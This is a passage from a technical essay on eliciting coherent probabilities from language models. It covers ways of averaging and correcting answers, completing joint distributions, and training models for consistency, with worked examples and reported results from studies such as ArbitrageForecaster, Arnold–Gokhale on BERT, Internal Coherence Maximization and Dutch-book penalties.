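A geometric average multiplies the two experts' answers, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Pettigrew proves that the order of averaging and correcting makes no difference if least-squares correction is paired with arithmetic averages, or rescaling with geometric ones. With least squares, the order can still matter if a correction has to stop at zero to avoid a negative probability. He argues for using a matching pair because otherwise one has to pick an order, possibly without a good reason.

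The argument doesn't determine which pair to use. For language models, least squares with arithmetic averages is probably the better default, because a good set of test questions includes overlapping events, and geometric averages depend on how one divides the possibilities. In an example from Pettigrew, two coherent experts assign probabilities to a pandemic this year, next year and in neither year. The first expert assigns 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and the second assigns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Geometric averaging over these three outcomes gives a 74.3% probability of a pandemic in one of the two years. Geometric averaging over only two outcomes, a pandemic in one of the two years or in neither, gives 75.0%. Arithmetic averaging gives 70% in both cases.

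The weights could also depend on coherence, so that the most incoherent members of a panel count for less. Coherence and accuracy were closely linked in Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models, which is a reason to try this. But coherent answers can be uninformative. A model that answers 0.50 to every question and its opposite would get the highest possible weight. Weights based on past accuracy avoid this problem, but they require questions whose outcomes are known.

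### Stated numbers as measurements

Projection finds the coherent answers nearest to the original ones, whether or not the system has a coherent opinion behind them. In 1979 Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown proposed an alternative that assumes such an opinion exists. They treated a person's stated probabilities as noisy measurements of a coherent set and used Bayesian statistics to infer that set, much as a surveyor reconciles three measured angles of a triangle that add up to 181 degrees.

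Predd and colleagues point out that the two approaches can give the same result. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same variance for every answer, the most likely coherent set is the least-squares projection. If some answers are noisier than others, the projection should weight each answer by 1 divided by the variance of its error. A tester can estimate that variance by repeating and rewording questions. The measurement approach can also allow for known biases, such as a pull towards one half, which the tester should undo before projecting.

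Treating the answers as measurements also lets us test that assumption. Suppose each of the four answers about A and B has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The gap between the two sums would then have a standard deviation of 0.20, so there could well be a coherent opinion behind answers with the observed gap of 0.20. But if each number is already the average of 25 independent answers, the standard deviation of each error falls to 0.02 and that of the gap to 0.04. A gap of 0.20 would then be five standard deviations, too large to attribute to noise. Projection would still return 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85, but there would be little reason to call these the system's opinion.

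Treating the answers as noisy measurements also lets us calculate how much noise a correction removes. The four answers have to satisfy one equation, so projection removes, on average, a quarter of the total squared error from independent noise. The nine questions about a football match in the earlier protocol depend on only two free numbers, so their answers have to satisfy seven equations, and projection removes seven ninths. This is a good reason to ask redundant questions. However, projection can't remove a coherent error. If all nine answers overrate the home team by ten points in a consistent way, projection leaves them unchanged.

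### Correcting answers one at a time

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether correction makes a language model a better forecaster. It used ten kinds of check, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1. Violations are scored using a hypothetical market maker that quotes the model's answers as prices. The score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by moving those prices. For ordinary events, the new prices are the same as the binary Kullback–Leibler correction. For example, if a model gives 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite, the trader moves them to 0.45 and 0.55.

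Models that violated the checks less tended to forecast better, but this depended on the check. On questions written from news articles, the correlation between violations and the Brier score was 0.71 for a check on conditional probabilities and −0.36 for a check on opposites, so models with more conflicts between opposites tended to forecast slightly better. Anyone who weights models by coherence therefore has to choose the checks carefully.

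The researchers then built ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answers as it gives them. When someone asks a question, the program writes related questions, puts each to the model separately, corrects the whole set and returns the corrected answer to the original question. It can also repeat the process, by correcting the answers to the related questions in the same way first. They tested it with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

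| Related questions | Brier score after one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | – |
| The opposite | 0.204 | 0.201 |
| A paraphrase | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| The opposite and a paraphrase | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| A second event that might affect the first | 0.172 | 0.173 |

The correction improved the score by at most 0.014 and worsened it by as much as 0.019. Paleka and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The benefit from paraphrases may be unrelated to coherence, since averaging two answers to the same question reduces noise anyway. In the last row, the program gets the probability of the second event from the model, along with the probabilities of the first event with and without the second, then applies the law of total probability. This may help by bringing in information that the model would otherwise not have used.

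The losses are consistent with the theorem, because it guarantees a lower total error over all the corrected answers, and the researchers scored only the answer to the original question. Suppose the model gives 0.70 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite, and the event happens. The correction lowers the first answer to about 0.55, which more than doubles its squared error. The answer about the opposite improves by more, but it isn't scored. If GPT-4o mini is worse at judging negated questions than plain ones, correcting with the opposite will tend to make its better answers worse.

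The fix for one kind of conflict also did not carry over to the others. Four rounds of correction with opposites cut the average violation for opposites from 0.036 to 0.004, but the average over all ten checks rose from 0.030 to 0.046. The largest increases were in checks involving "and" and conditional probabilities.

Correcting answers on demand doesn't guarantee coherence even on the check used to correct them. Suppose a model gives 0.50 to a question, 0.60 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.70 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers the first question by combining 0.50 and 0.60, which gives about 0.55. It answers the second by combining 0.60 and 0.70, which gives 0.65, so the two answers still differ. More rounds bring the answers closer together but require many more calls to the model. With all ten checks, one round takes 49 calls per question, and each further round multiplies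 that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimate that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. Projecting a fixed list of answers once, and then using only the corrected list, avoids the problem for the events on the list.

### When one answer is wrong

Projection can spread the error in one bad answer over several good ones. Suppose the system correctly gives 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.40 for "A and B", but gives 0.90 for "A or B", which should be 0.70. Least squares moves each of the three correct answers by 0.05 and lowers the wrong one only to 0.85. The total squared distance from the right answers falls from 0.04 to 0.03, but a user who needed only the probability of A now gets 0.65 instead of 0.60.

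The problem gets worse with extreme answers and a distance that favours them. Hess and Levine give an example with three exclusive outcomes stated at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.99. If 0.99 is a mistake for 0.30, the other two answers were fine, but none of the following three methods recovers the right answers. Binary Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89, which reduces a sound estimate of 0.60 to 0.11. The reverse direction gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66, and least squares gives 0, 0.305 and 0.695.

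A tester can't tell from the four numbers for A and B which one is wrong, because changing any one of them by 0.20 would make the set coherent. A further question can help. If the system gives 0.30 to "neither A nor B", the answers conflict in two places, and both involve "A or B". It is the only answer whose removal leaves the other four coherent. The tester could ask that question again in new wordings, or minimise the sum of the absolute changes instead of their squares. The second method tends to produce one large change rather than many small ones, and here it would lower 0.90 to 0.70 and leave the other answers alone. However, it no longer guarantees a lower total error, because 0.90 was the better forecast if A or B does happen.

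Even with redundant questions, the answer that disagrees with the others may be the only correct one, because a model might repeat the same misunderstanding in four answers and avoid it in the fifth. The more reliable kind of answer can also differ between models, as it did in Potash's comparison of direct answers with totals. The best way to choose the weights is therefore to test the model on similar questions with known answers and measure how far off each kind of answer usually is.

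## Completing a joint distribution from a limited set of answers

Projection gave a full joint distribution for A and B because the tester had asked about four events, which was enough to fix every atom. Suppose instead that the only answers are 0.65 for A and 0.55 for B. These are coherent, but many joint distributions fit them. If x is the probability that both events happen, the atoms are:

| | B | Not B |
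|---|---|---|
| **A** | x | 0.65 − x |
| **Not A** | 0.55 − x | x − 0.20 |

No atom can be negative, so x must be at least 0.20 (from the bottom-right entry) and at most 0.55 (from the bottom-left entry). Any value in between is possible. In general, if A has probability a and B has probability b, the probability of "A and B" is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b.

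The probability of B given A is x / 0.65, which could be anything from 0.31 to 0.85, so we can't tell from the two answers whether A makes B more or less likely.

The individual probabilities of ten events supply only 10 of the 1,023 numbers needed to specify their joint distribution. Asking about all 45 pairs as well would still leave 968 undetermined. Getting a single distribution therefore requires further questions or assumptions.

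Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, use a forecasting example to show that the choice of assumption can be costly. Two shops expect to sell 40 and 60 units, but management says the total will be 85. Six methods of adjusting the figures to match this total gave the first shop between 27.5 and 51.1 units. When the adjusted figures were used as stock levels, the worst method had an expected cost 61% above the best, though not all six were designed to minimise cost. All six would pass a check that the figures sum to 85.

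### Ranges, assumptions and further questions

The most cautious option is to keep every joint distribution that fits the answers and to report ranges of probabilities. For any event, linear programming finds the lowest and highest probability that the answers allow. The analyst contributes only the list of events and their logical relations. A range is sometimes enough to make a decision. An insurer who is offered $60 for a policy that pays $100 if A and B both happen can expect to profit, because the expected payout is at most $55.

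Keeping the whole set of distributions is better than listing a separate range for each probability. Here the probability of "A and B" ranges from 0.20 to 0.55 and that of "A or B" from 0.65 to 1, but they can't both be at the top of their ranges because they always sum to 1.20.

Someone who needs a single number can choose the distribution with maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. To calculate it, multiply each atom's probability by its logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign. In the example, the entropy is highest where its slope with respect to x is zero, which happens when

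x(x − 0.20) = (0.65 − x)(0.55 − x).

The x² terms cancel, leaving x = 0.3575. This is 0.65 × 0.55, so maximum entropy treats A and B as independent.

This choice is made because any other value of x would assume a connection between A and B that the answers don't support. But independence is also an assumption, and it can be badly wrong. Suppose a system gives each of ten loans a 10% chance of default. Maximum entropy puts the chance that all ten default at one in ten billion, while the answers allow anything up to 10%. A recession could make all ten borrowers default together, and the system's answers might well have reflected that risk if it had been asked. The system supplied only 10 of the 1,023 numbers needed to specify this joint distribution, and the analyst's assumption of independence determined the rest.

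The maximum entropy distribution also depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. If a system gives a home win in a football match a probability of 0.45 and provides no other probabilities, maximum entropy assigns 0.275 each to a draw and an away win. If the analyst lists narrow and heavy away wins separately, maximum entropy splits the remaining 0.55 three ways, and the total probability of an away win rises to 0.367.

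Asking another question avoids such assumptions. With two events, one more answer is enough, whether it is the probability of "A and B", "A or B" or "B given A". An answer outside the permitted range would show that the system is incoherent.

With more events, some questions are much more useful than others. Suppose an outdoor concert needs a healthy singer (0.90), dry weather (0.60) and a permit (0.50). The probability of having all three could be anything from 0 to 0.50. Here is how much a question about each pair would narrow that range:

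| Next question | Width of the remaining range |
|---|---|
| Healthy singer and dry weather | 0.40 to 0.50, depending on the answer |
| Healthy singer and permit | 0.40 |
| Dry weather and permit | 0.10 |

The last question is best because the singer will almost certainly be healthy, so most of the uncertainty is about how likely the other two events are to happen together. If the system answers 0.30, the probability of all three must be between 0.20 and 0.30. For a longer list, a computer can try the possible answers to each candidate question and pick the question that leaves the narrowest range on average. A tester can also ask about all three events at once and check the answer against the narrower range, since systems can misjudge combinations.

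### Assuming a network

A Bayesian network can need far fewer questions than a full joint distribution. The analyst draws arrows to each event from its parents, the events that bear directly on it, and the system gives the event's probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. A yes-or-no event with p yes-or-no parents takes 2ᵖ questions. If none of ten such events has more than two parents, the total is at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 questions, compared with 1,023 for the full joint distribution. The saving shrinks quickly as parents are added, since an event with ten parents takes 1,024 questions.

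Each arrow missing from the network is an assumption, and these assumptions determine the probabilities that the system's answers leave open. In the network about Ann's bus, the system's five answers give a probability of 0.14 that it rains and she misses her meeting. This figure assumes that rain affects the meeting only through the bus. Without that assumption, the same five answers allow any probability from 0.072 to 0.26. To test it, one can ask the system how likely Ann is to miss the meeting when the bus is late, first if it is raining and then if it is dry. If the two answers differ, the network needs an arrow from rain to the meeting.

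The answers to a network's questions can't conflict, because each sets a number that the others don't determine. Any set of numbers between 0 and 1 will produce a coherent joint distribution, so getting one is no evidence that the system was coherent. Testing the system's coherence requires asking questions whose answers the network already implies, such as how likely Ann is to miss the meeting overall.

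In *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, Rahul and Chowdhury (2026) used this approach to study why people consult practitioners of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. They took the arrows between eight variables from theories in health psychology, and a language model playing a panel of different people supplied the 99 numbers. They then generated artificial data from the finished network and re-estimated the numbers from that data, which can't add information about real patients. Their finding that social norms matter more than self-confidence therefore reflects the theories and the language model's answers.

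### How accurate the filled-in networks are

Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, tested GPT-4o and other now-old models on 80 published Bayesian networks. They gave the models each network's arrows and compared the resulting probabilities with the published ones. Most models came closer than a baseline that made every outcome equally likely. Asking about each outcome separately and rescaling the answers to sum to one usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once.

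Token probabilities did worse than random numbers, probably because the researchers obtained them by asking for the most probable outcome, which doesn't show how probable that outcome is.

The published numbers are an imperfect standard, because some come from experts' judgments and the models' training data may have included them. Nafar and colleagues therefore also used networks to classify cases in nine real datasets. They combined GPT-4o's probabilities with data by treating the probabilities as imaginary cases. For example, if GPT-4o gives an outcome a probability of 0.75, weighted as ten cases, and the outcome occurs in 4 of 10 real cases, the combined estimate is (7.5 + 4) / 20 = 0.575.

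The table shows average F1 scores, which penalize both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.50. In the simple network, the only arrows run from the category to be predicted to each of the other variables.

| Source of the probabilities | Arrows learned from data | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Ten real cases alone | 0.63 | 0.69 |
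| GPT-4o and ten real cases | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All training cases alone | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o and all training cases | 0.72 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's probabilities were less useful than ten real cases, but adding them helped when data were scarce. The middle column overstates how well scarce data perform, because the researchers learned the arrows from the full training data. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With learned arrows, GPT-4o alone scored 0.87 on one dataset, better than using all the training cases, and 0.24 on another, much worse than guessing.

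*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has the language model choose the factors as well. The model lists considerations that might favour one of two outcomes, picks those that apply to a situation and states how probable each one makes the outcome. A program then combines these probabilities. The researchers tested whether the method could tell which of two situations supports an outcome more strongly, or whether they support it equally, using human judgments as the standard. With Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, the method had an F1 score of 0.606, compared with 0.470 when the researchers simply asked the same model for probabilities.

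Much of the improvement depended on the researchers' design. When they stopped sorting the considerations into groups, the score fell to 0.400, below the simple question's score. Part of their program also assumes that the considerations are independent given the outcome. Two considerations that each give an outcome a probability of 0.70 therefore combine to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84, even if they are the same point in different words.

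The program also starts by treating the two outcomes as equally likely. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 10%, and the model correctly assigns it 10% given each of two irrelevant facts separately. The formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1%, because it counts the outcome's rarity twice.

More recent models still judge conditional probabilities better on some datasets than on others. *PromptNCE* (2026) compares answers from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with probabilities derived from people's responses. The correlation was 0.72 for whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.35 on a dataset of words and 0.23 on one about emotions. A prompt that contrasted possible answers raised these correlations to 0.80, 0.45 and 0.27.

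A language model can also propose the arrows, though not reliably. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) counts one error for each arrow that must be added, removed or reversed to get the accepted network. On a network about Covid, the language model made 45 errors without seeing any data, while three standard algorithms made 29 to 36 after seeing 100 cases. On another network, the language model made about 16 errors and the algorithms made 31 to 35.

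### Too many conditional answers

A tester can also have more conditional probabilities than a joint distribution needs. Two yes-or-no events have four, since each event can be conditioned on the other happening or not, but three numbers determine their joint distribution. Ten events, each conditioned on the other nine, have 5,120 conditional probabilities, but their joint distribution has only 1,023 free numbers.

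Suppose a system gives these answers about rain and a bus:

- The bus is late with probability 0.50 if it rains and 0.20 if it is dry.
- It is raining with probability 0.80 if the bus is late and 0.20 if it is on time.

No answer gives the overall probability of rain, but the four conditional probabilities let us calculate it in two ways. When the bus is late, the odds of rain are 4 to 1. Rain makes a late bus 2.5 times as likely, so the overall odds of rain are 4 / 2.5 = 1.6, a probability of 62%. The same calculation for on-time buses gives odds of 0.25 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.4, a probability of 29%. The answers are therefore incompatible, meaning that no joint distribution has all four as its conditional probabilities.

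A quicker test compares odds ratios. The odds of a late bus are 1 in rain and 0.25 in dry weather, a ratio of 4. The odds of rain are 4 if the bus is late and 0.25 if it is on time, a ratio of 16. The two ratios are equal in any joint distribution, so no joint distribution fits these answers. For quantities with more than two values, *Listening to the Noise* (2024) restates a general condition. Both sets of answers must rule out the same combinations, and dividing one set by the other must give a table in which each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column.

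### The nearest compatible distribution

Ordinary projection doesn't directly apply here, because a conditional probability is a ratio of sums of atoms. The statisticians Barry Arnold and Dattaprabhakar Gokhale published a method for this case in 1998. It looks for the joint distribution whose conditional distributions are closest to the stated ones, adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences with equal weight for every condition. Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, describe the procedure:

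1. Start with the same probability for every atom.
2. For each atom, add the two stated conditional probabilities that concern it. For "rain and late", these are 0.50 for a late bus given rain and 0.80 for rain given a late bus, which sum to 1.30.
3. Divide by 1/P(rain) + 1/P(late), using the current joint distribution, and do the same for the other atoms.
4. Rescale the atoms to sum to 1, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until they stop changing.

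The first round gives 0.325 for "rain and late", 0.175 for "rain and on time", 0.10 for "dry and late" and 0.40 for "dry and on time". The final values are 0.230, 0.180, 0.082 and 0.508, which put the overall probability of rain at 41%. The conditional probabilities have each moved by about 0.06:

| | Stated | Nearest compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Late, if it rains | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Late, if it is dry | 0.20 | 0.14 |
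| Rain, if the bus is late | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Rain, if the bus is on time | 0.20 | 0.26 |

Once the procedure has settled, the two conditional probabilities for each atom have the same sum as the stated ones, so a reader can check the result. For "rain and late", 0.56 and 0.74 add up to 1.30, as the stated probabilities did. The system supplied all four answers, but the analyst chose the measure of distance and gave every condition equal weight, however rarely it occurs.

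Multiplying the two conditional probabilities for each atom and rescaling is simpler, but it counts the connection between the events twice. With the original, compatible numbers for the bus, this method gives "rain and late" a probability of 0.28 instead of 0.20.

### Results on masked language models

Masked language models routinely produce more conditional probabilities than are needed to determine a joint distribution. Torroba Hennigen and Kim applied the Arnold–Gokhale method to two sizes of BERT, Google's masked model from 2018. They blanked out two words in each of 1,000 texts per dataset and built a joint distribution over every possible pair of words. They measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words.

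When the blanks were next to each other, the Arnold–Gokhale method lowered perplexity in all four combinations of model and dataset. For the smaller BERT on sentences from a reasoning dataset, perplexity was 74.7 when the researchers treated the two words as independent, 126.0 when they multiplied the conditional probabilities, and 21.6 with the Arnold–Gokhale method. On that dataset, the new distribution was also slightly better than BERT at predicting one word given the other, although BERT was trained for exactly this task. On news articles it was slightly worse.

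The method is hard to scale because each pair of blanks required more than 28,000 runs of the model, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added blank. The new distribution also matched BERT's original predictions less closely for the words that actually occurred than for the vocabulary as a whole, possibly because the method gives every condition equal weight.

Later masked models haven't removed the incompatibility. Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, compared odds ratios for pairs of words in five models, including the newer ModernBERT. The average gap between the logarithms of the two ratios was between 0.64 and 0.80, so the ratios typically differed by a factor of about two. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did no better than the smaller ones. GPT-2, which generates text from left to right, had a gap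 of exactly zero.

A tester could also get a single distribution by fixing the order of the questions, just as the rule for choosing which blanks to fill next determines a diffusion language model's distribution in *DUEL* (2026). Asking for the probability of rain and then only for the bus given the weather would produce a joint distribution with an odds ratio of 4, while starting with the bus and then asking about the weather given the bus would produce one with an odds ratio of 16.

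## Getting consistent answers by search or training

Projecting or completing a list of answers makes that list consistent, but the system's next answer may conflict with it. Researchers have also changed how the system produces its answers, by searching for sets of answers that fit together and by training models to give consistent ones.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and look for the "true" and "false" labels that best fit together according to a pretrained model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives every complete set of labels a score:

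score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is the sum, over all claims, of the logarithm of the probability the model gives a claim's hidden label when shown all the other claims with their labels. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a rule the researchers supply, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be right. Without such rules, labelling everything "true" would score well, because each label would be easy to guess from the rest. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions.

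A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so the search builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favouring those with logical ties to claims that already have labels.
3. Give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent way of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
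5. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Step 5 helps the search recover from poor early choices. A change that lowers the score by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 1, but less than 1% when T is 0.1. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels the search found.

With Llama 3 models, this method worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels for judging maths solutions and spotting common misconceptions. For judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it beat fine-tuning on labels from crowdworkers. Asking the pretrained models directly was often no better than guessing, so they contained information that a direct question didn't bring out. The researchers also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant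 scored about as well as a version trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the method fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. The labels they wanted were perfectly consistent, but nothing in the model connected the quality of a poem with the sun.

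Even when the method succeeds, it returns only one label per claim, which amounts to choosing a single atom. This doesn't recover degrees of belief, because a claim to which the model assigns a probability of 60% gets the same label as one to which it assigns 99%.

### Coherence as a short description

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on compression, for why labels that fit together should be correct. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, calculated by conditioning each answer on the earlier ones. An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable sets, so the most coherent set has the shortest description. For example, if a model gives four successive answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their joint probability is 0.324 and recording them takes about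 1.6 bits. Answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would take about 5.8 bits.

Preferring rules with short descriptions is a standard precaution in machine learning, because many rules can fit a few correct labels and complicated ones often fail on new cases. But which rules count as short depends on the code used to describe them. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from a code based on the distribution closest to the one that produced the data. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available.

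In this account, the information comes from pretraining, and the search for coherence uses it. This fits the failure with the poems, since pretraining doesn't give a model a simple concept of "better" that means "mentions the sun".

The theorem assumes that some correct labels are available. Wen and colleagues used the search without any, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when that works. The theory also assumes that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which the researchers describe as an approximation for a model learning from examples in its prompt.

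Internal Coherence Maximization also differs from the theory in that it predicts each label from all the others, so two labels can support each other circularly. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.10 to two claims both being true and 0.90 to both being false. Given either label, it predicts the other with certainty, so "both true" and "both false" get the same score for mutual predictability. Predicting each answer only from the ones before it does distinguish them, because the total then reflects the joint probability. "Both true" takes 3.3 bits to encode, and "both false" takes 0.15 bits.

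### Answering until the probabilities settle

Kim and colleagues have a method that does produce probabilities. They have a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, then use the distribution the model settles into. The probabilities drift over the first few answers. To make them settle sooner, Kim and colleagues first ask the question in the ordinary way one or more times, then put these "seed answers" into the context before the repeated answering begins.

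They also trained the models to start with the probabilities they would otherwise reach after several steps. The training penalises the difference between the average distribution at an early step and the one at a later step, up to the sixth, and moves the early one towards the later one. For example, if option A has a probability of 0.60 at the first step and averages 0.45 by the sixth, training pushes the 0.60 towards 0.45. The researchers call this penalty a self-consistency loss.

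Training greatly reduced the drift in both Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on all three sets of questions. The table gives Llama's accuracy, followed by its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time when it is 70% confident has an error of 0.10.

| | General knowledge | School science | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 61.2%, 0.246 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 78.0%, 0.107 |
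| Repeated, no seeds | 46.0%, 0.176 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 50.0%, 0.127 |
| Repeated, five seeds | 61.2%, 0.128 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 78.0%, 0.197 |
| Trained, one seed | 62.3%, 0.123 | 81.5%, 0.194 | 78.0%, 0.114 |
| Trained, five seeds | 62.2%, 0.157 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 77.0%, 0.067 |

In a lay summary, Kim and colleagues say that the settled distributions "drastically improve" calibration. With training, calibration was better than for direct questions on all three sets when five seeds were used, but worse on two of them with one seed.

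The effect of seeding also casts doubt on the idea that repeated answering uncovers a belief the model already had. If it did, the model should settle on the same distribution with or without seeds. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the average result unchanged, but on the commonsense questions it raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as asking directly. The settled distribution seems to depend heavily on the initial context.

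Kim and colleagues caution that stable averages are necessary for a Bayesian reading of the model but not sufficient. For example, a model might pick A or B at random and then strictly alternate. The average probability of A is 50% at every step, so the averages never drift. But after an A, the model gives A a probability of 0 at the next step and 1 at the step after that, which violates the martingale property. Even a model that has this property may be badly calibrated.

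### Penalising Dutch books

The self-consistency loss compares a model's answers to one question. Andrews proposed using the Dutch-book measure as a training penalty to make answers to related questions consistent. A program would generate events with known logical relations, query the model for their probabilities, and penalise it by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against those probabilities.

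Dragonevskiy (2026) tried this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* and also gave a reason why ordinary training leaves models inconsistent. Suppose half of the training text on some question comes from an author who says yes and half from an author who says no. The first author writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the casual ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives yes a probability of 0.80 when the question is formal and 0.20 when it is casual. A bettor could ask casually to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is yes for 20 cents, then ask formally and sell it back for 80 cents. More data wouldn't help, because the model is already predicting the text correctly. Style is evidence about who wrote the training text, but a user's style isn't evidence about whether the answer is yes.

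Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on simple facts. In some runs he added a penalty for the profit a bettor could make when the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation didn't sum to 1, and when it gave the same statement different probabilities in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. A later experiment added an "anchor", which penalised squared errors on the statements whose truth was known.

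| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty | Facts, penalty and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from formats (average) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| New facts judged correctly | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Chains of comparisons judged correctly | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

The penalty almost eliminated the conflicts between statements and their negations, even for statements that weren't in the training data. Without the anchor, however, two of the four runs became consistent only because their probabilities stopped tracking the truth, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. Either every probability moved to 0.5, or the probabilities were extreme and agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

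With the anchor, eight of ten runs met his standard for stability. The later experiment also used a weaker penalty and kept the best version from each run, so the anchor may not account for all of the improvement. The anchor alone reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit from formats, so the betting penalty produced the improvement on formats.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from a different family. On a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, one of four runs collapsed, but a few more runs with adjusted settings did not. All these tests used statements built from templates, so the logical relations between them were already known. In ordinary text, a system would have to find the relations first. As a step towards this, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose bets from a mixture of real Dutch books and decoys. The network learned to put 75%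 of its stake on the real ones, up from about 50%.

Training for coherence may not always be necessary. Andrews cites 2025 work in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made the forecasts more consistent, although nobody had trained for consistency. But in Dragonevskiy's results, training on facts alone made the answers slightly less consistent.

### Two proposals for training from the start

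The most ambitious plan comes from LawZero, the organisation whose Predictor prompted Potash's tests. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would assign probabilities to statements instead of continuing text. It could answer a question in two ways. In the example of Ann's bus, the Predictor might directly give a probability of 0.40 that the bus is late. Alternatively, a second component, the Explainer, could suggest rain as a factor. The Predictor would then give 0.40 for rain, 0.50 for a late bus if it rains and 0.20 if it doesn't, which combine to a 0.32 probability that the bus is late. Training would penalise such disagreements between the two answers.

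Besides making the two routes agree, the training objective must have a single best solution, the distribution obtained by starting with a broad prior and updating on all the data by Bayes' theorem. To keep the Predictor from just repeating what people say, the data would separate facts from claims. If someone claims on a website that the Earth is flat, the data would record only that the website contains that claim. Whether the Earth is flat would be a hidden fact, and the Predictor would have to estimate its probability from everything else it had learned.

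Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that this separation would let people ask what an AI "actually believes rather than what a human would say". ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a system to report what it internally represents as true. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves this problem, because the Predictor could still hold information that it can't express in statements.

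Their paper sets out requirements and arguments but doesn't report a trained Predictor. The requirements include a program to separate facts from claims, which the paper specifies but doesn't supply. They also acknowledge that a real Predictor would never be exactly coherent. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, LawZero has raised about $35 million, but training such a model at the scale of the leading systems would cost billions.

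The researcher Abram Demski makes a related proposal in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. He would label the training text with details such as its author and date, then train the model to answer queries about texts in a consistent way:

- *Rewording*: "father of" and "male parent of" should produce the same distribution over answers.
- *Chains*: asking for someone's father, and then for that person's father, should give the same distribution as asking for the paternal grandfather.
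- *Inversion*: inferring a date from a text should match generating a text from a date.

By Bayes' theorem, the probabilities a model gives for a text's date should match the probabilities with which it generates that text for each date. Suppose the model treats 10% of all texts as coming from the 1950s, and generates a certain phrase in 3% of texts from that decade and 0.3% of others. Given the phrase, it should assign the 1950s a probability of 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.0027), or about 53%. If it assigns 80%, training would penalise the difference. When a text fits many dates, the right answer is a distribution over all of them. This addresses one reader's objection that a text saying only "Saturday, last quarter" of the moon doesn't reveal its date.

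Demski offers these ideas for others to test and reports no experiments. He describes the resulting model as a microscope into its training data, so even a fully successful model might give a coherent account of what people have written, including their mistakes.

### False answers that fit together

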